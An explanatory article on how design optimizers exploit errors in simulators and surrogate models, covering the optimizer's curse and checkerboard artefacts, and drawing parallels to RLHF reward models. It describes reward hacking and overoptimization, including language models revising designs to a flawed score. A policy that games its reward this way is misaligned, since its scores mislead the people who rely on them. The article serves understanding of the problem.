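# How engineering design optimizers exploit simulator flaws, and what carries over to reward models

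## Design optimization, simulators and reward models

Design optimization uses numerical algorithms to choose the dimensions, shape or component values of an engineered product. An engineer specifies what may change and what counts as better, a computer program predicts how each candidate would perform, and an algorithm called the optimizer uses the predictions to pick the next candidate. Engineers design wings, structures and electronic circuits this way. Companies that build language models use a similar procedure to turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. A neural network called a reward model predicts how much people would like an answer, and training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. In both cases the optimizer works only from the predictions, so a design or an answer can score higher because of a prediction error rather than a real improvement.

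### The design loop

Suppose an engineer is designing a steel bracket, a flat arm 200 millimetres long and 40 wide, with one end fixed to a wall and a load of 500 newtons (about the weight of 50 kilograms) hanging from the other. The arm may taper, so the engineer can vary its thickness at the wall and its thickness at the tip. These two thicknesses are the design variables, or degrees of freedom. The objective is the computed quantity that the optimizer raises or lowers, and here it lowers the mass. To keep the bracket strong enough, a constraint limits the bending stress (the internal force per unit area that bending causes) to at most 150 megapascals everywhere along the arm.

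The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) explains why stress makes a better constraint than objective. An engineer who minimized stress would end up with a heavy, overdesigned part, when the real aim is a light part with an adequate safety factor. The design variables also need bounds. A lower limit on thickness looks too obvious to write down, but without it the optimizer will find that negative sizes yield negative weight. In general form the problem reads:

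minimize f(x), by varying x between its lower and upper bounds, subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

Here x is the list of design variables and f is the objective. Each g is a quantity that must stay below a limit (for the bracket, the stress minus 150 megapascals), and each h is a quantity that must equal a fixed value.

For a part this simple, elementary beam theory can replace a simulation. The stress at any point is 6 × load × distance from the load, divided by width × thickness². Suppose the search starts with an arm 10 millimetres thick throughout, which has a mass of 0.63 kilograms and a stress at the wall of exactly 150 megapascals. The optimizer then computes the gradient, the rate at which each computed quantity changes with each design variable. Taking a millimetre off either end saves 31 grams. Thinning the wall end raises the stress there at a rate of 30 megapascals per millimetre,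 while thinning the tip leaves the wall stress unchanged, so the optimizer thins the tip. When the tip reaches 5 millimetres, the mass is 0.47 kilograms, and any further thinning would break the stress limit just short of the wall. Making the wall end slightly thicker then allows a much thinner tip, and the search settles at 10.6 millimetres at the wall and 3.5 at the tip. The mass is now 0.44 kilograms, and the stress is highest halfway along the arm. The optimizer stops because no small change to either thickness would make the bracket lighter without breaking the limit.

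Some optimizers, such as genetic algorithms, don't use gradients. A genetic algorithm evaluates a population of trial designs, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Gradient-free methods are easy to set up because they need only the values of the objective and constraints from the simulation, but they need far more evaluations as the number of design variables grows. In one example in *Engineering Design Optimization*, adding variables increased the number of evaluations from 67 to 206 for a gradient-based search, and from 103 to over 32,000 for a gradient-free search.

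Engineers run a slower loop around this automatic one. The first formulation of a problem rarely yields a practical design, so they inspect the result, change the objective, constraints or design variables, and run the optimizer again. They can then validate the design with a more accurate simulation, a physical experiment, or both.

### What the simulator computes

A bracket with bolt holes and stiffening ribs has no convenient stress formula. The laws of elasticity still apply, but they are differential equations that hold at every point of the metal, and a computer can handle only a finite list of numbers. The program therefore divides the bracket into a mesh of small cells. The finite-element method, the usual choice for structures, solves for the displacements of particular points of the mesh, such as the corners of the cells, and uses simple prescribed functions to fill in the displacement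 between them. Requiring forces to balance at each of these points gives as many equations as unknowns.

The solver is the program that finds the unknowns. Many solvers start with a guess and improve it step by step until the residuals (the amounts by which the equations fail to balance) drop below a chosen tolerance. The program uses the displacements to calculate how far each cell has stretched, then calculates the stress from the stretching.

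A flow solver treats the air around an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, in much the same way. It divides the surrounding space into cells and, in the finite-volume method, balances the mass, momentum and energy entering and leaving each one. Adding up the pressure and friction over the surface gives the lift and drag. These results hold for one operating point, a condition such as a particular speed and lift, and an airliner flies through many in a single flight.

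A finer mesh generally brings the approximate solution closer to the exact solution of the equations but takes more computing time. Flow problems in three dimensions commonly involve millions of equations, according to *Engineering Design Optimization*, and an optimizer often runs the analysis thousands of times, whereas an engineer studying a design by hand may run it dozens of times. Teams therefore have to choose a fidelity (how closely the evaluation follows reality) that is practical to run at every step of the search. A finer mesh does not correct equations that leave out some of the physics, so engineers separate verification, which is checking that the program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which is comparing the results with experiments.

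Circuit designers don't need a mesh, because a circuit already consists of separate parts joined at a limited number of points, called nodes. Their best-known simulator is SPICE, from the University of California, Berkeley. Nagel recalls in *The Origins of SPICE* that "friendly users" had the program in the autumn of 1971 and that everyone else learned of it from a conference paper in April 1973. SPICE grew out of an earlier Berkeley program, CANCER. The historical note *SPICE developed (University of California, Berkeley, U.S.A.)* explains that CANCER solved for the unknown voltages at the nodes. The equations combine the rule that the currents flowing into a node must equal those flowing out with a mathematical model of how each component passes current.

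*SPICE Version 2G User's Guide*, by Vladimirescu, Zhang and colleagues, lists the components that this later version of the program accepts, including resistors, capacitors, inductors, diodes and three kinds of transistor. The program offers a dc analysis, which finds the steady voltages and currents; a transient analysis, which follows them through time; and an ac analysis, which computes how the circuit responds to small signals of different frequencies. An optimizer can vary the widths of the transistors in an amplifier, read the gain and power consumption from SPICE, and search for the circuit that reaches the required gain with the least power.

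### Surrogate models

If one simulation takes six hours, a thousand of them in sequence take 250 days. In *Recent advances in surrogate-based optimization*, Forrester and Keane say that aerospace designers turned to surrogate models because simulations take so long. A surrogate model is a fast function that engineers fit to a limited number of simulation or test results and then use in their place. *Engineering Design Optimization* describes it as a curve fit. A surrogate is worth using when fitting an adequate one takes fewer simulations than optimizing directly on the simulator. It also helps with noisy data, because a smooth curve through scattered results gives the optimizer usable gradients.

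Engineers first choose which designs to simulate. A regular grid soon requires too many simulations as design variables are added. Ten values for each of two variables require 100 simulations, and ten values for each of six require a million. Latin hypercube sampling, a common alternative, divides each variable's range into as many intervals as there are simulations to run, then places the designs so that every interval of every variable contains exactly one. Engineers then fit an approximate model to the results. Li and Li (2024) report in *Multi-Fidelity Methods for Optimization* that response surfaces, typically low-order polynomials, work well for mildly nonlinear problems, while Gaussian processes and radial basis functions, which are more flexible, generally suit strongly nonlinear ones.

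The optimizer then searches the surrogate, which takes almost no computation per evaluation. The engineers usually simulate some of the designs it finds, add the results to the data, refit the surrogate and repeat. This step is called infill, and some procedures skip it and use the first surrogate throughout. The surrogate has to be accurate enough to lead the optimizer to the true optimum, but it need not be accurate everywhere.

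Surrogates can also combine data from different sources. A team with many results from a crude, fast simulation and only a few from an accurate one can fit a model that uses the accurate results to correct the crude ones.

### Reward models and policies

There is no equation for how helpful an answer is, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds an objective from these choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, the first step used about 10,000 examples, the second 33,000 prompts and the third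 31,000 prompts.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers to it, one of which a person has marked as better. The chosen answer need not be correct, only better than its rival. The reward model is usually a language model itself, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the human choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

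P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. An option whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent probability, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across the data set. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the probabilities, and a single reward has no meaning on its own.

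The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the whole answer, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats with new prompts. The usual algorithms need only the score for each answer, not the reward model's gradient. In that respect they resemble a gradient-free design search, although they do compute gradients within the policy.

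One more term completes the objective. The policy starts out as a capable model, and developers want to keep it near that starting point, partly to prevent overoptimization, in which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. They therefore subtract a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

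KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all y of P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If the starting model gives each of two answers half of the time, a policy that gives the first answer 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.37. If the starting model gives the first answer only once in a thousand times, a policy that gives it half of the time has a divergence of 2.76. The penalty is therefore largest when the policy favours answers that the starting model would hardly ever write. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so the training program samples answers from the policy and averages the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for them.

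The factor β sets how heavily divergence is penalized relative to reward, and developers choose it by trial. In *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on methods for training reward models, the researchers tried 0.01 and 0.05 for policy training and kept 0.01. They trained their Bradley-Terry reward model in a single pass over HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of human comparisons from NVIDIA, because such models tend to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

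RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert writes that in 2026 developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and no learned reward model is needed. They still rely on preferences for qualities like tone, clarity and helpfulness, though many of the comparisons now come from other AI models. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and that an AI label costs less than a cent.

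The two loops line up as follows. True performance, in either column, means how well the design or answer serves its purpose in reality.

| | Engineering design | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Dimensions, shapes or component values | The parameters of the policy, often billions of them |
| What scores it | A simulation, or a surrogate model fitted to simulations or tests | A reward model fitted to preference pairs, less the KL penalty |
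| What the score stands for | True performance of the finished product in use | True quality of the answer for the person who asked |
| What a trusted check costs | Hours or more of computing for an accurate simulation; a prototype and a test rig for an experiment | About $1 to more than $10 for each human comparison |

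## Why searching for the best score finds errors in the score

Let S(x) be the score that an evaluation gives to design x, T(x) the design's true performance in the same units, and E(x) the difference between them:

S(x) = T(x) + E(x)

Higher scores are better, so quantities to be minimized, such as mass or drag, enter with a minus sign. When an optimizer moves from one design to another, the score rises by the change in true performance, T, plus the change in evaluation error, E. Exploitation is the part of a score increase that comes from an error or omission in the evaluation rather than from better true performance. If the score rises by 10 and true performance by 7, the other 3 are exploitation, even though the new design is better than the old one.

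Optimizers can also exploit errors in constraints. If a simulation understated the stress in the bracket, the search would settle on an arm that is lighter but too weak. Kenway and Martins (2017), in *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, faced this problem when choosing a constraint against buffet, the shaking of a wing when airflow separates from its surface. They rejected one common estimate of when buffet begins, partly because an optimizer could have shifted the estimate by altering the wing's behaviour at lower lift. They write that effective optimizers "invariably exploit limitations in the numerical models" or gaps in how engineers have posed the problem.

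An optimizer can exploit a simulator's errors only if they differ between designs. If a flow solver overstates the drag coefficient by 0.0005 on every wing, every result is wrong, but no wing gains an advantage.

A failed search is a different problem again, because the score itself stays poor. More searching should fix a failed search but make exploitation worse. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) tested this on genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that engineers put into cells to carry out logical operations. Flynn used a simple simulator to pick designs, then scored the same designs against two more detailed references. One reference covered the burden on the cell's growth, which the simulator leaves out. As the search intensified, the shortfall from the best available design grew from 0.56 to 0.67 of the possible range. The other reference covered how clearly the circuit's "on" and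 "off" outputs differ. The simulator's top design was also the best by this reference, and the shortfall fell from 0.31 to 0.20. Both references are calculated from laboratory measurements of single components, so they estimate true performance rather than measure it.

An odd-looking design may also be a real discovery. If T rises as much as S, the optimizer has done what its users wanted. A strange shape can raise suspicion, but only an evaluation that doesn't share the score's error can show whether the improvement is real.

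Researchers who train AI systems use the related term reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies the term when a reward correlates with the true reward on the ordinary behaviour of a starting policy, but optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. This definition is narrower than that of exploitation. A policy whose score rose by 10 and whose true quality rose by 7 would count as exploitation but not as reward hacking.

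### Four sources of error

Errors in an evaluation come from four places, and each calls for a different correction. The bracket can illustrate them all.

| Source | Example in the bracket | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error in the solver | A coarse mesh understates the stress in a sharp corner | A finer mesh or a tighter tolerance |
| Physics missing from the model | The equations treat steel as perfectly elastic, so the simulated arm can never bend permanently | A fuller physical model, which the engineers compare with experiments |
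| Requirements missing from the problem | Nobody specified a sideways load, though people will bump into the arm | Another load, constraint or operating point |
| Error in a fitted surrogate | A curve fitted to 60 simulations gives too low a stress for arms with very thin tips | More simulations of such arms |

An optimizer can exploit a missing requirement even when the simulation is accurate. If engineers evaluate an airfoil at only a few speeds, the optimizer may add bumps that suit those speeds. The airfoil may really have low drag at those speeds, and a more accurate solver would show the same thing. A reward model is a fitted surrogate, because developers fit it to a limited sample of human choices. It can also have missing requirements, if the people comparing answers overlook something that matters to the eventual user.

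A power module, the package of transistors that switches the current in an electric vehicle, shows how hard the sorting can be in practice. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) optimizes a module whose transistors sit on a ceramic plate between two layers of copper. The optimizers could change the thickness of each layer and the kind of ceramic. Simulating the manufacture of one design took about 2.9 hours, so Yeh ran only 60 simulations, fitted surrogates to 48 of them and kept 12 for testing. Two of the optimizers, searching for the lowest stress in the ceramic, chose designs with predicted stresses of about 9.6 megapascals. Full simulations of those designs gave about 13, worse than the 10.6 of a design already in the database.

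This error seems to come from both the surrogate and the simulations used to fit it. The optimizers had pushed many of their designs to the limits of the allowed thicknesses, where Yeh had run the fewest simulations. When Yeh simulated four of the original designs again on a finer mesh, the stress also changed, by between −16 and +15 per cent. The program averages the stress over calculation points within 0.1 millimetres of the ceramic's surface, and the depth of those points depends on how thick the ceramic is. An optimizer that changes the thickness therefore also moves the points, and the data Yeh used to fit the surrogate contained this artefact. Adding the newly simulated designs to the data cut the surrogate's error from 26 per cent to about 10, but Yeh could not separate the remainder from the mesh error.

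The case also involves missing physics. The solver had no complete law for how solder slowly deforms under load, so Yeh used a simplified one, and no single setting of it matched the measured warping at all three stages of manufacture. The four sources are distinct causes, but a single discrepancy can have several of them. Simulating the chosen design shows only the gap between the surrogate and the simulator. Engineers have to refine the mesh and measure actual hardware to find the gap between the simulator and the real module.

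### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the design with the highest score can inflate the winning score even when the evaluation is unbiased. Suppose two designs are equally good, and each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. Both scores are too low a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, at least one is too high, so the winner's score is too high. The winner's error therefore averages 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5, although each design's error averages zero.

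Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their examples and a short proof. Let w be the design with the highest score and b the design with the highest true performance. Then

S(w) − T(w) ≥ S(w) − T(b) ≥ S(b) − T(b)

The first step holds because no design truly performs better than b, and the second because no design scores higher than w. The last expression is b's error. The scores don't affect which design is b, so its error averages zero like any other design's. The winner's error, S(w) − T(w), is never smaller than b's, so its average is at least zero. That average is above zero if errors sometimes put another design ahead of b. The errors don't have to be normally distributed or independent for the proof to hold.

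The size of the effect depends on how many designs are compared. If all the designs are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the design with the largest positive error gets the best score. On average, that score is too high by 1.5 among 10 designs, by 2.5 among 100, by 3.2 among 1,000, and by only about 4.9 among a million.

Selecting the highest score favours overestimates most when the designs are equally good, because errors alone then determine which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, consider three designs with evenly spaced true values. When the true values are equal, the chosen design's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. When neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the average is 0.54, corrected from the 0.22 first published. Errors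 shared by all the designs also reduce the effect, because an overestimate common to every score doesn't change which design is chosen.

When true performance varies as well, the winner's lead is partly real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the shares for language-model systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the best. The true part of the lead is, on average,

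h² = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

The rest of the winner's apparent advantage, a fraction 1 − h², is error. Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will appear in its offspring. If true performance varies as much as the error, h² is one half, so half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1 and engineers compare 100 designs. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the best score is about 3.5 above average, but the winning design is really only about 1.8 better than average.

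The top-scoring design is still the best choice available, provided that all the scores are equally noisy. The curse is that its estimate is too high, so a team that expected 3.5 will get 1.8. If some designs have noisier scores than others, they are chosen too often, which makes the choice worse as well. Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis, with larger adjustments for less reliable estimates. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know what probabilities to use.

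The same arithmetic applies to auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It also applies to best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. Assuming a normal distribution can understate the problem there, because if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, they can account for nearly all of the winning answer's lead.

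### Errors that a search can follow

The optimizer's curse describes a choice among designs whose errors are independent draws. A simulator normally gives the same error each time it runs the same design, and neighbouring designs tend to have similar errors. An optimizer that uses gradients follows the slope of S, which is the slope of T plus the slope of E, and nothing in the calculation separates the two. Near the true optimum, the slope of T is almost zero, so the slope of E determines where the search goes next.

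A simulator error can do more harm when a design has more variables. Suppose the optimizer starts at the best possible design, where moving any variable by a distance d reduces true performance by d²/2, while an error in the simulator adds 0.1 × d to the score. The optimizer moves each variable by 0.1, because moving it further would lower the score. Each variable then contributes a false gain of 0.01 and a real loss of 0.005, so the score rises by 0.005 per variable. With two variables the total real loss is 0.01, which nobody would notice, but with 200 it is 1.0, and the score has risen by the same amount. The optimizer's curse, by contrast, grows slowly with the number of designs compared. The outcome here is also worse, because the optimizer has damaged a design that was already ideal, whereas the winner in the earlier example was disappointing but still better than the average design.

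In *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025) trained a neural network to predict the pressure of a fluid in a porous material from the material's permeability. They then used the gradients of this network in three searches for a permeability pattern that would give a required pressure. The relative error of the result was 0.876 when the search began from a random pattern, 0.134 when it began from a plausible one, and 0.023 when a second network restricted the search to patterns like those in the training data.

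Searches without gradients can also follow errors in the score, because they build new candidates from previous high scorers. In Flynn's experiments, when language models saw the low-compute simulator's score and revised their circuits, their average shortfall rose from 0.60 after one round to 0.74 after five. By contrast, drawing more independent proposals and keeping the best lowered one model's shortfall from 0.90 to 0.78 and barely moved the other's from 0.88, though both had started high.

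Engineers can remove the inflation caused by random noise if they select a design with one set of measurements and judge it with another, because the errors in the second set did not affect which design won. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that this fails when the model is systematically wrong, because a model of the same form fitted to new data will be wrong in the same places. They also expect the problem to grow with the number of features a model uses, since bias can then occur in more places.

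### Accurate on average, wrong at the optimum

There is a serious objection to all this. If a model is accurate, optimizing on it should do little harm, since the result can only be as bad as the model. In one form the claim is a theorem. Suppose that the score is never wrong by more than ε for any design the search can reach. Then

T(w) ≥ S(w) − ε ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ T(b) − 2ε

If the surrogate is never off by more than ε, the chosen design is at most 2ε worse than the true best. For example, an error of at most 1 per cent of the performance range means the chosen design falls short of the best by at most 2 per cent of that range. Yang and colleagues prove a similar bound for their method, with an extra term for how closely the second network can reproduce the best design.

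This argument assumes that the error never exceeds ε, but engineers usually report an average error over a set of test designs, and an optimizer doesn't pick designs at random from that set. Laidlaw and colleagues add that in many realistic cases a reward can differ from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations, so no useful ε exists.

Bastani and colleagues give an example in which a model is accurate on average but wrong about the design the optimizer picks. A design variable t ranges from 0 to 1. True performance rises steadily from 0 at t = 0 to 100 at t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1, much as thinning a part might improve it until it broke. An analyst with unlimited, noise-free data fits a straight line through the origin. The line's root-mean-square error is only 5.8, because the line is badly wrong over just the last hundredth of the range. The optimizer picks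 t = 1, where predicted performance is 99.5 and true performance is zero. Moving the peak closer to 1 can make the average error arbitrarily small, but the optimizer still picks t = 1.

The confusion is common among researchers who study such decisions. Bastani and colleagues found 53 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used a fitted model to estimate the benefit of decisions optimized from data, and 25 of them defended the estimate by citing the model's accuracy. To see how large the mistake could be, they created artificial data on assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could beat a random one. With the usual method, they still estimated employment gains of about 60 per cent.

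Aerodynamic surrogates show a milder version of this problem. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that predicts the lift and drag of airfoils. Its average drag error can be as low as 0.37 per cent when air flows smoothly over the surface. But for the design with the best predicted ratio of lift to drag, that ratio was off by about 9 per cent. Part of the increase arises because dividing lift by drag amplifies errors in both, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. *HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general pattern an "optimization illusion". In the design of microchip inductors, a surrogate that is accurate on test examples can still predict that a design meets its target when a full simulation shows a clear miss.

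Poor average accuracy is still a useful warning. On Yeh's 12 test designs, the surrogate for the module's warping accounted for 99 per cent of the variation, while the ceramic stress surrogate accounted for only about 31 per cent. At the optimized designs, the warping predictions stayed within 1.1 per cent, but the stress predictions failed. The solder strain surrogate accounted for about 83 per cent of the variation, which many engineers would accept, yet it was wrong by up to 33 per cent at the designs with the lowest predicted strain.

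## Mesh and solver errors: checkerboard structures and other numerical artefacts

Solver errors are usually small, and engineers can reduce most of them by refining the mesh. But an optimizer can still produce a whole design that depends on one. During the 1990s, structural optimizers often returned parts with large areas of solid and empty cells in a checkerboard pattern. The solver calculated that these areas were very stiff, although in a real part the solid cells would be connected only at their corners.

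### A density for every cell

Checkerboards appear in topology optimization, a kind of structural design in which the optimizer decides where to put material and where to leave holes. The engineer divides the space the part may occupy into cells and gives each cell a density, from 0 for empty to 1 for solid. Each density is a design variable, so a single part can have thousands, while a tapered bracket needs only two.

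The usual objective is compliance, which is the load multiplied by the distance that the loaded points move. A stiff part moves little, so the optimizer looks for the lowest compliance that a fixed amount of material allows:

minimize F · u, by varying each density ρᵢ between ρ_min and 1, subject to ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + … ≤ V

F is the load, u the displacements the solver computes, vᵢ the volume of cell i, and V the permitted volume of material. The lower bound ρ_min is a small number such as 0.001 rather than zero, because an empty region with zero density could leave the solver's equations without a unique solution.

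The finished design should contain only solid and empty cells, because a half-dense cell can't be cut out of steel. But Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, explain that methods restricted to densities of 0 and 1 often fail on large problems. Engineers therefore allow intermediate densities but penalize them. In the popular SIMP method (simple isotropic material with penalization), a cell with density ρ has ρᵖ times the stiffness of solid material. The exponent p is typically 3, according to *Assessing Finite Element Choice in Structural Topology Optimization* (2026). A cell with a density of 0.5 then uses half the material of a solid cell but has only an eighth of the stiffness, so the optimizer usually does better by making some cells solid and others empty.

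### Why the solver overrates a checkerboard

Some researchers at first thought the checkerboards were a fine-grained structure that was optimal in some way. Sigmund and Petersson credit two studies from the mid-1990s with showing otherwise. In one of them, Díaz and Sigmund compared the computed stiffness of checkerboards with that of evenly spread material and concluded that the checkerboards were artificially stiff.

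A large checkerboard sheet is made of identical two-by-two blocks of square cells. In each block, the lower-left and upper-right cells are solid and the other two are empty. A load pulls the sheet equally in both directions. Each cell is a four-node element, so the solver computes displacements only at its four corners, or nodes, and fills in the rest with a simple formula.

Suppose the whole sheet stretches evenly. Every solid cell then carries the same stress as it would in a completely solid sheet, and the empty cells carry none. The solver converts the stress in each cell into forces on its corners. At the node in the middle of the block, the lower-left cell pulls down and to the left, while the upper-right cell pulls up and to the right just as hard. These forces cancel, as they do at all the other nodes. Even stretching therefore satisfies the solver's equations, so the solver returns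 it as the answer. Half of the sheet carries the full stress, so the computed stiffness is half that of a solid sheet.

In a real sheet, the solid squares would touch only at their corners, which have no width to carry a load. The squares would separate, so the true stiffness is practically zero. A four-node element overestimates the stiffness because its displacement formula cannot represent material right next to a corner stretching far more than the rest of the cell.

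Rearranging the same material more sensibly would not justify the computed figure either. Under two perpendicular stresses s₁ and s₂, the compliance of a solid sheet, per unit of volume, is

(s₁² + s₂² − 2νs₁s₂) / E

E is Young's modulus, which measures the stiffness of the material, and ν is Poisson's ratio, which measures how much the material narrows when stretched. From the theory of composite materials, taking away half of the material adds at least

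(|s₁| + |s₂|)² / E

to the compliance, whatever the arrangement of the other half. Dividing the solid sheet's compliance by the total gives the greatest possible stiffness of a half-full sheet, as a fraction of the solid sheet's. For a metal with a Poisson's ratio of one third, which is close to that of aluminium, the figures are as follows.

| Load on the sheet | Physical limit for half the material | Checkerboard, computed with four-node elements | Uniform density of 0.5 with p = 3 |
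|---|---|---|---|
| Pull in one direction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Shear (s₁ = −s₂) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Equal pull in both directions | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

Stripes of material running along the load reach the physical limit on stiffness for a pull in one direction, but they barely resist a pull across them. The checkerboard's computed stiffness is the same for every load, so it exceeds the limit only where stress acts in more than one direction. This fits *Checkerboard Problem to Topology Optimization of Continuum Structures* (2013), which reports that the pattern in a cantilever beam appeared where shear stress was high.

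The last column shows why the optimizer produces a checkerboard instead of an even grey. With p = 3, the checkerboard appears four times as stiff as an even grey that uses the same amount of material. Engineers introduced the exponent to get rid of half-dense cells, but it also increases the reward for alternating solid and empty ones.

### Patterns that the displacements cannot register

With p = 1, a uniform density of 0.5 also has half the stiffness of a solid sheet, so the checkerboard has no advantage, but the solver still has a defect. If we add 0.1 to the density of every second cell of the uniform sheet, in a checkerboard pattern, and subtract 0.1 from the rest, the extra forces cancel at every node, as before. The solver returns the same displacements and compliance, so the objective does not penalize the pattern.

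Jog and Haber developed a general account of this defect in *Stability of finite element models for distributed-parameter optimization and topology design* (1994; journal version 1996). A topology optimization approximates both the density and the displacement, using a chosen set of functions for each. If the displacement functions are too simple for the density functions, some density patterns have no proper effect on the response. Jog and Haber compared this to a known problem in computing Stokes flow, the slow flow of a viscous fluid, where a poor choice of functions for pressure and velocity produces similar cell-by-cell anomalies. They derived conditions for a stable combination and proposed patch tests, small calculations that help identify unstable elements.

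These conditions let an engineer reject a bad element before running any optimization, but passing them does not guarantee a design free of checkerboards. Rahmatalla and Swan (2004), in *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation*, report that, for elements with one density per cell, the analysis classed four-node elements as unstable and eight- and nine-node elements as stable. Checkerboards still appeared in a few cases with the supposedly stable elements, and later researchers also saw mild ones.

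Refining the mesh does not prevent checkerboarding if every new cell gets its own density, because the optimizer produces the same pattern with smaller squares. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) defines checkerboarding as an oscillation between neighbouring cells that persists as the cells shrink towards zero size. Engineers have to calculate displacements at a finer resolution than the densities, for example by dividing each density cell into several elements for the solver. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) attributes the success of this approach to smaller solver error.

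A simulated checkerboard may be twice as stiff as any real material could be, yet its effect on the score of a whole part can be modest. Bourdin (2001), in *Filters in topology optimization*, optimized the same beam on several meshes. A checkerboarded design on a 60 by 20 mesh had a compliance of 223. Designs without checkerboards had about 4 per cent more, with 232 on a 90 by 30 mesh and 233 on a 150 by 50 mesh. Bourdin attributes the low value on the coarse mesh to artificial stiffness and says that nobody should accept it. The comparison isn't clean, because a 195 by 65 mesh gave 224 without a checkerboard. Topology problems have many local optima, and runs on different meshes may settle in different ones. Even so, an engineer who saw a score only slightly better than expected would be unlikely to notice that part of the structure could not carry its load.

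### Finer meshes, finer bars

A finer mesh can also change the design when the solver is working correctly. This effect, called mesh dependence, appears in a beam that Sigmund and Petersson show optimized with 600 cells and again with 5,400. The second design has many more bars, and they are thinner. Ideally, the finer mesh would have produced the same structure with smoother edges.

The cause is the problem the engineer posed. Replacing a few large holes with many small ones, while keeping the same amount of material, generally makes the structure stiffer. For any design, one with finer holes can therefore do better, so the continuous problem has no best design. On a computer, the search ends only because the bars cannot be thinner than a mesh cell. As the cells shrink, the designs approach a material full of microscopic holes.

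These thin bars are stiffer under the physics that the solver models, so a more accurate solver would not remove them. The error is in the problem given to the optimizer, which leaves out that a workshop has to make the part and that very thin bars buckle. Engineers can tell the two faults apart by keeping the design fixed and recomputing its stiffness on a finer mesh. A checkerboard loses most of its apparent stiffness there, while a properly resolved bar keeps its own.

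In a milder form of mesh dependence, refining the mesh produces a different design that is no better. If a structure carries a simple pull in one direction, one thick bar is exactly as stiff as several thin ones with the same total cross-section, so the optimizer may return any of these designs. Sigmund and Petersson see no numerical way to break such a tie, although a manufacturing preference can settle it.

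### Improving the elements

Smoothing the final picture is the least helpful remedy. It makes the checkerboard look like grey material, but the optimizer has already chosen the design based on a false stiffness. Sigmund and Petersson warned in 1998 that many commercial programs smoothed the picture automatically.

Elements with eight or nine nodes address the cause. The extra nodes allow the material inside a cell to deform in more ways, so the solver captures more of the weakness at the corners. On a large mesh they roughly triple or quadruple the number of nodes, which substantially increases computing time. They also fail if the penalty on intermediate densities is too severe. Sigmund and Petersson cite an example in which these elements prevented checkerboards only when the penalty exponent p was below 2.29. At that exponent, a half-dense cell has 0.20 of the stiffness of a solid one,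 compared with 0.125 at the usual p = 3. The elements lower the computed stiffness of a checkerboard, but a harsher penalty also lowers the stiffness of the grey material it competes with, so the checkerboard can still be the stiffer of the two.

More elaborate elements don't always help. Long, Loveday and Groenwold (2009), in *Effects of planar element formulation and numerical integration order on checkerboard material layouts*, tested four-node elements that also track a rotation at each node, and found the checkerboard exactly as stiff as with ordinary four-node elements. They had more success with eight- and nine-node elements. A program calculates an element's stiffness by sampling it at a few interior points and adding up the results, and their modified sampling schemes reduced the checkerboard's stiffness.

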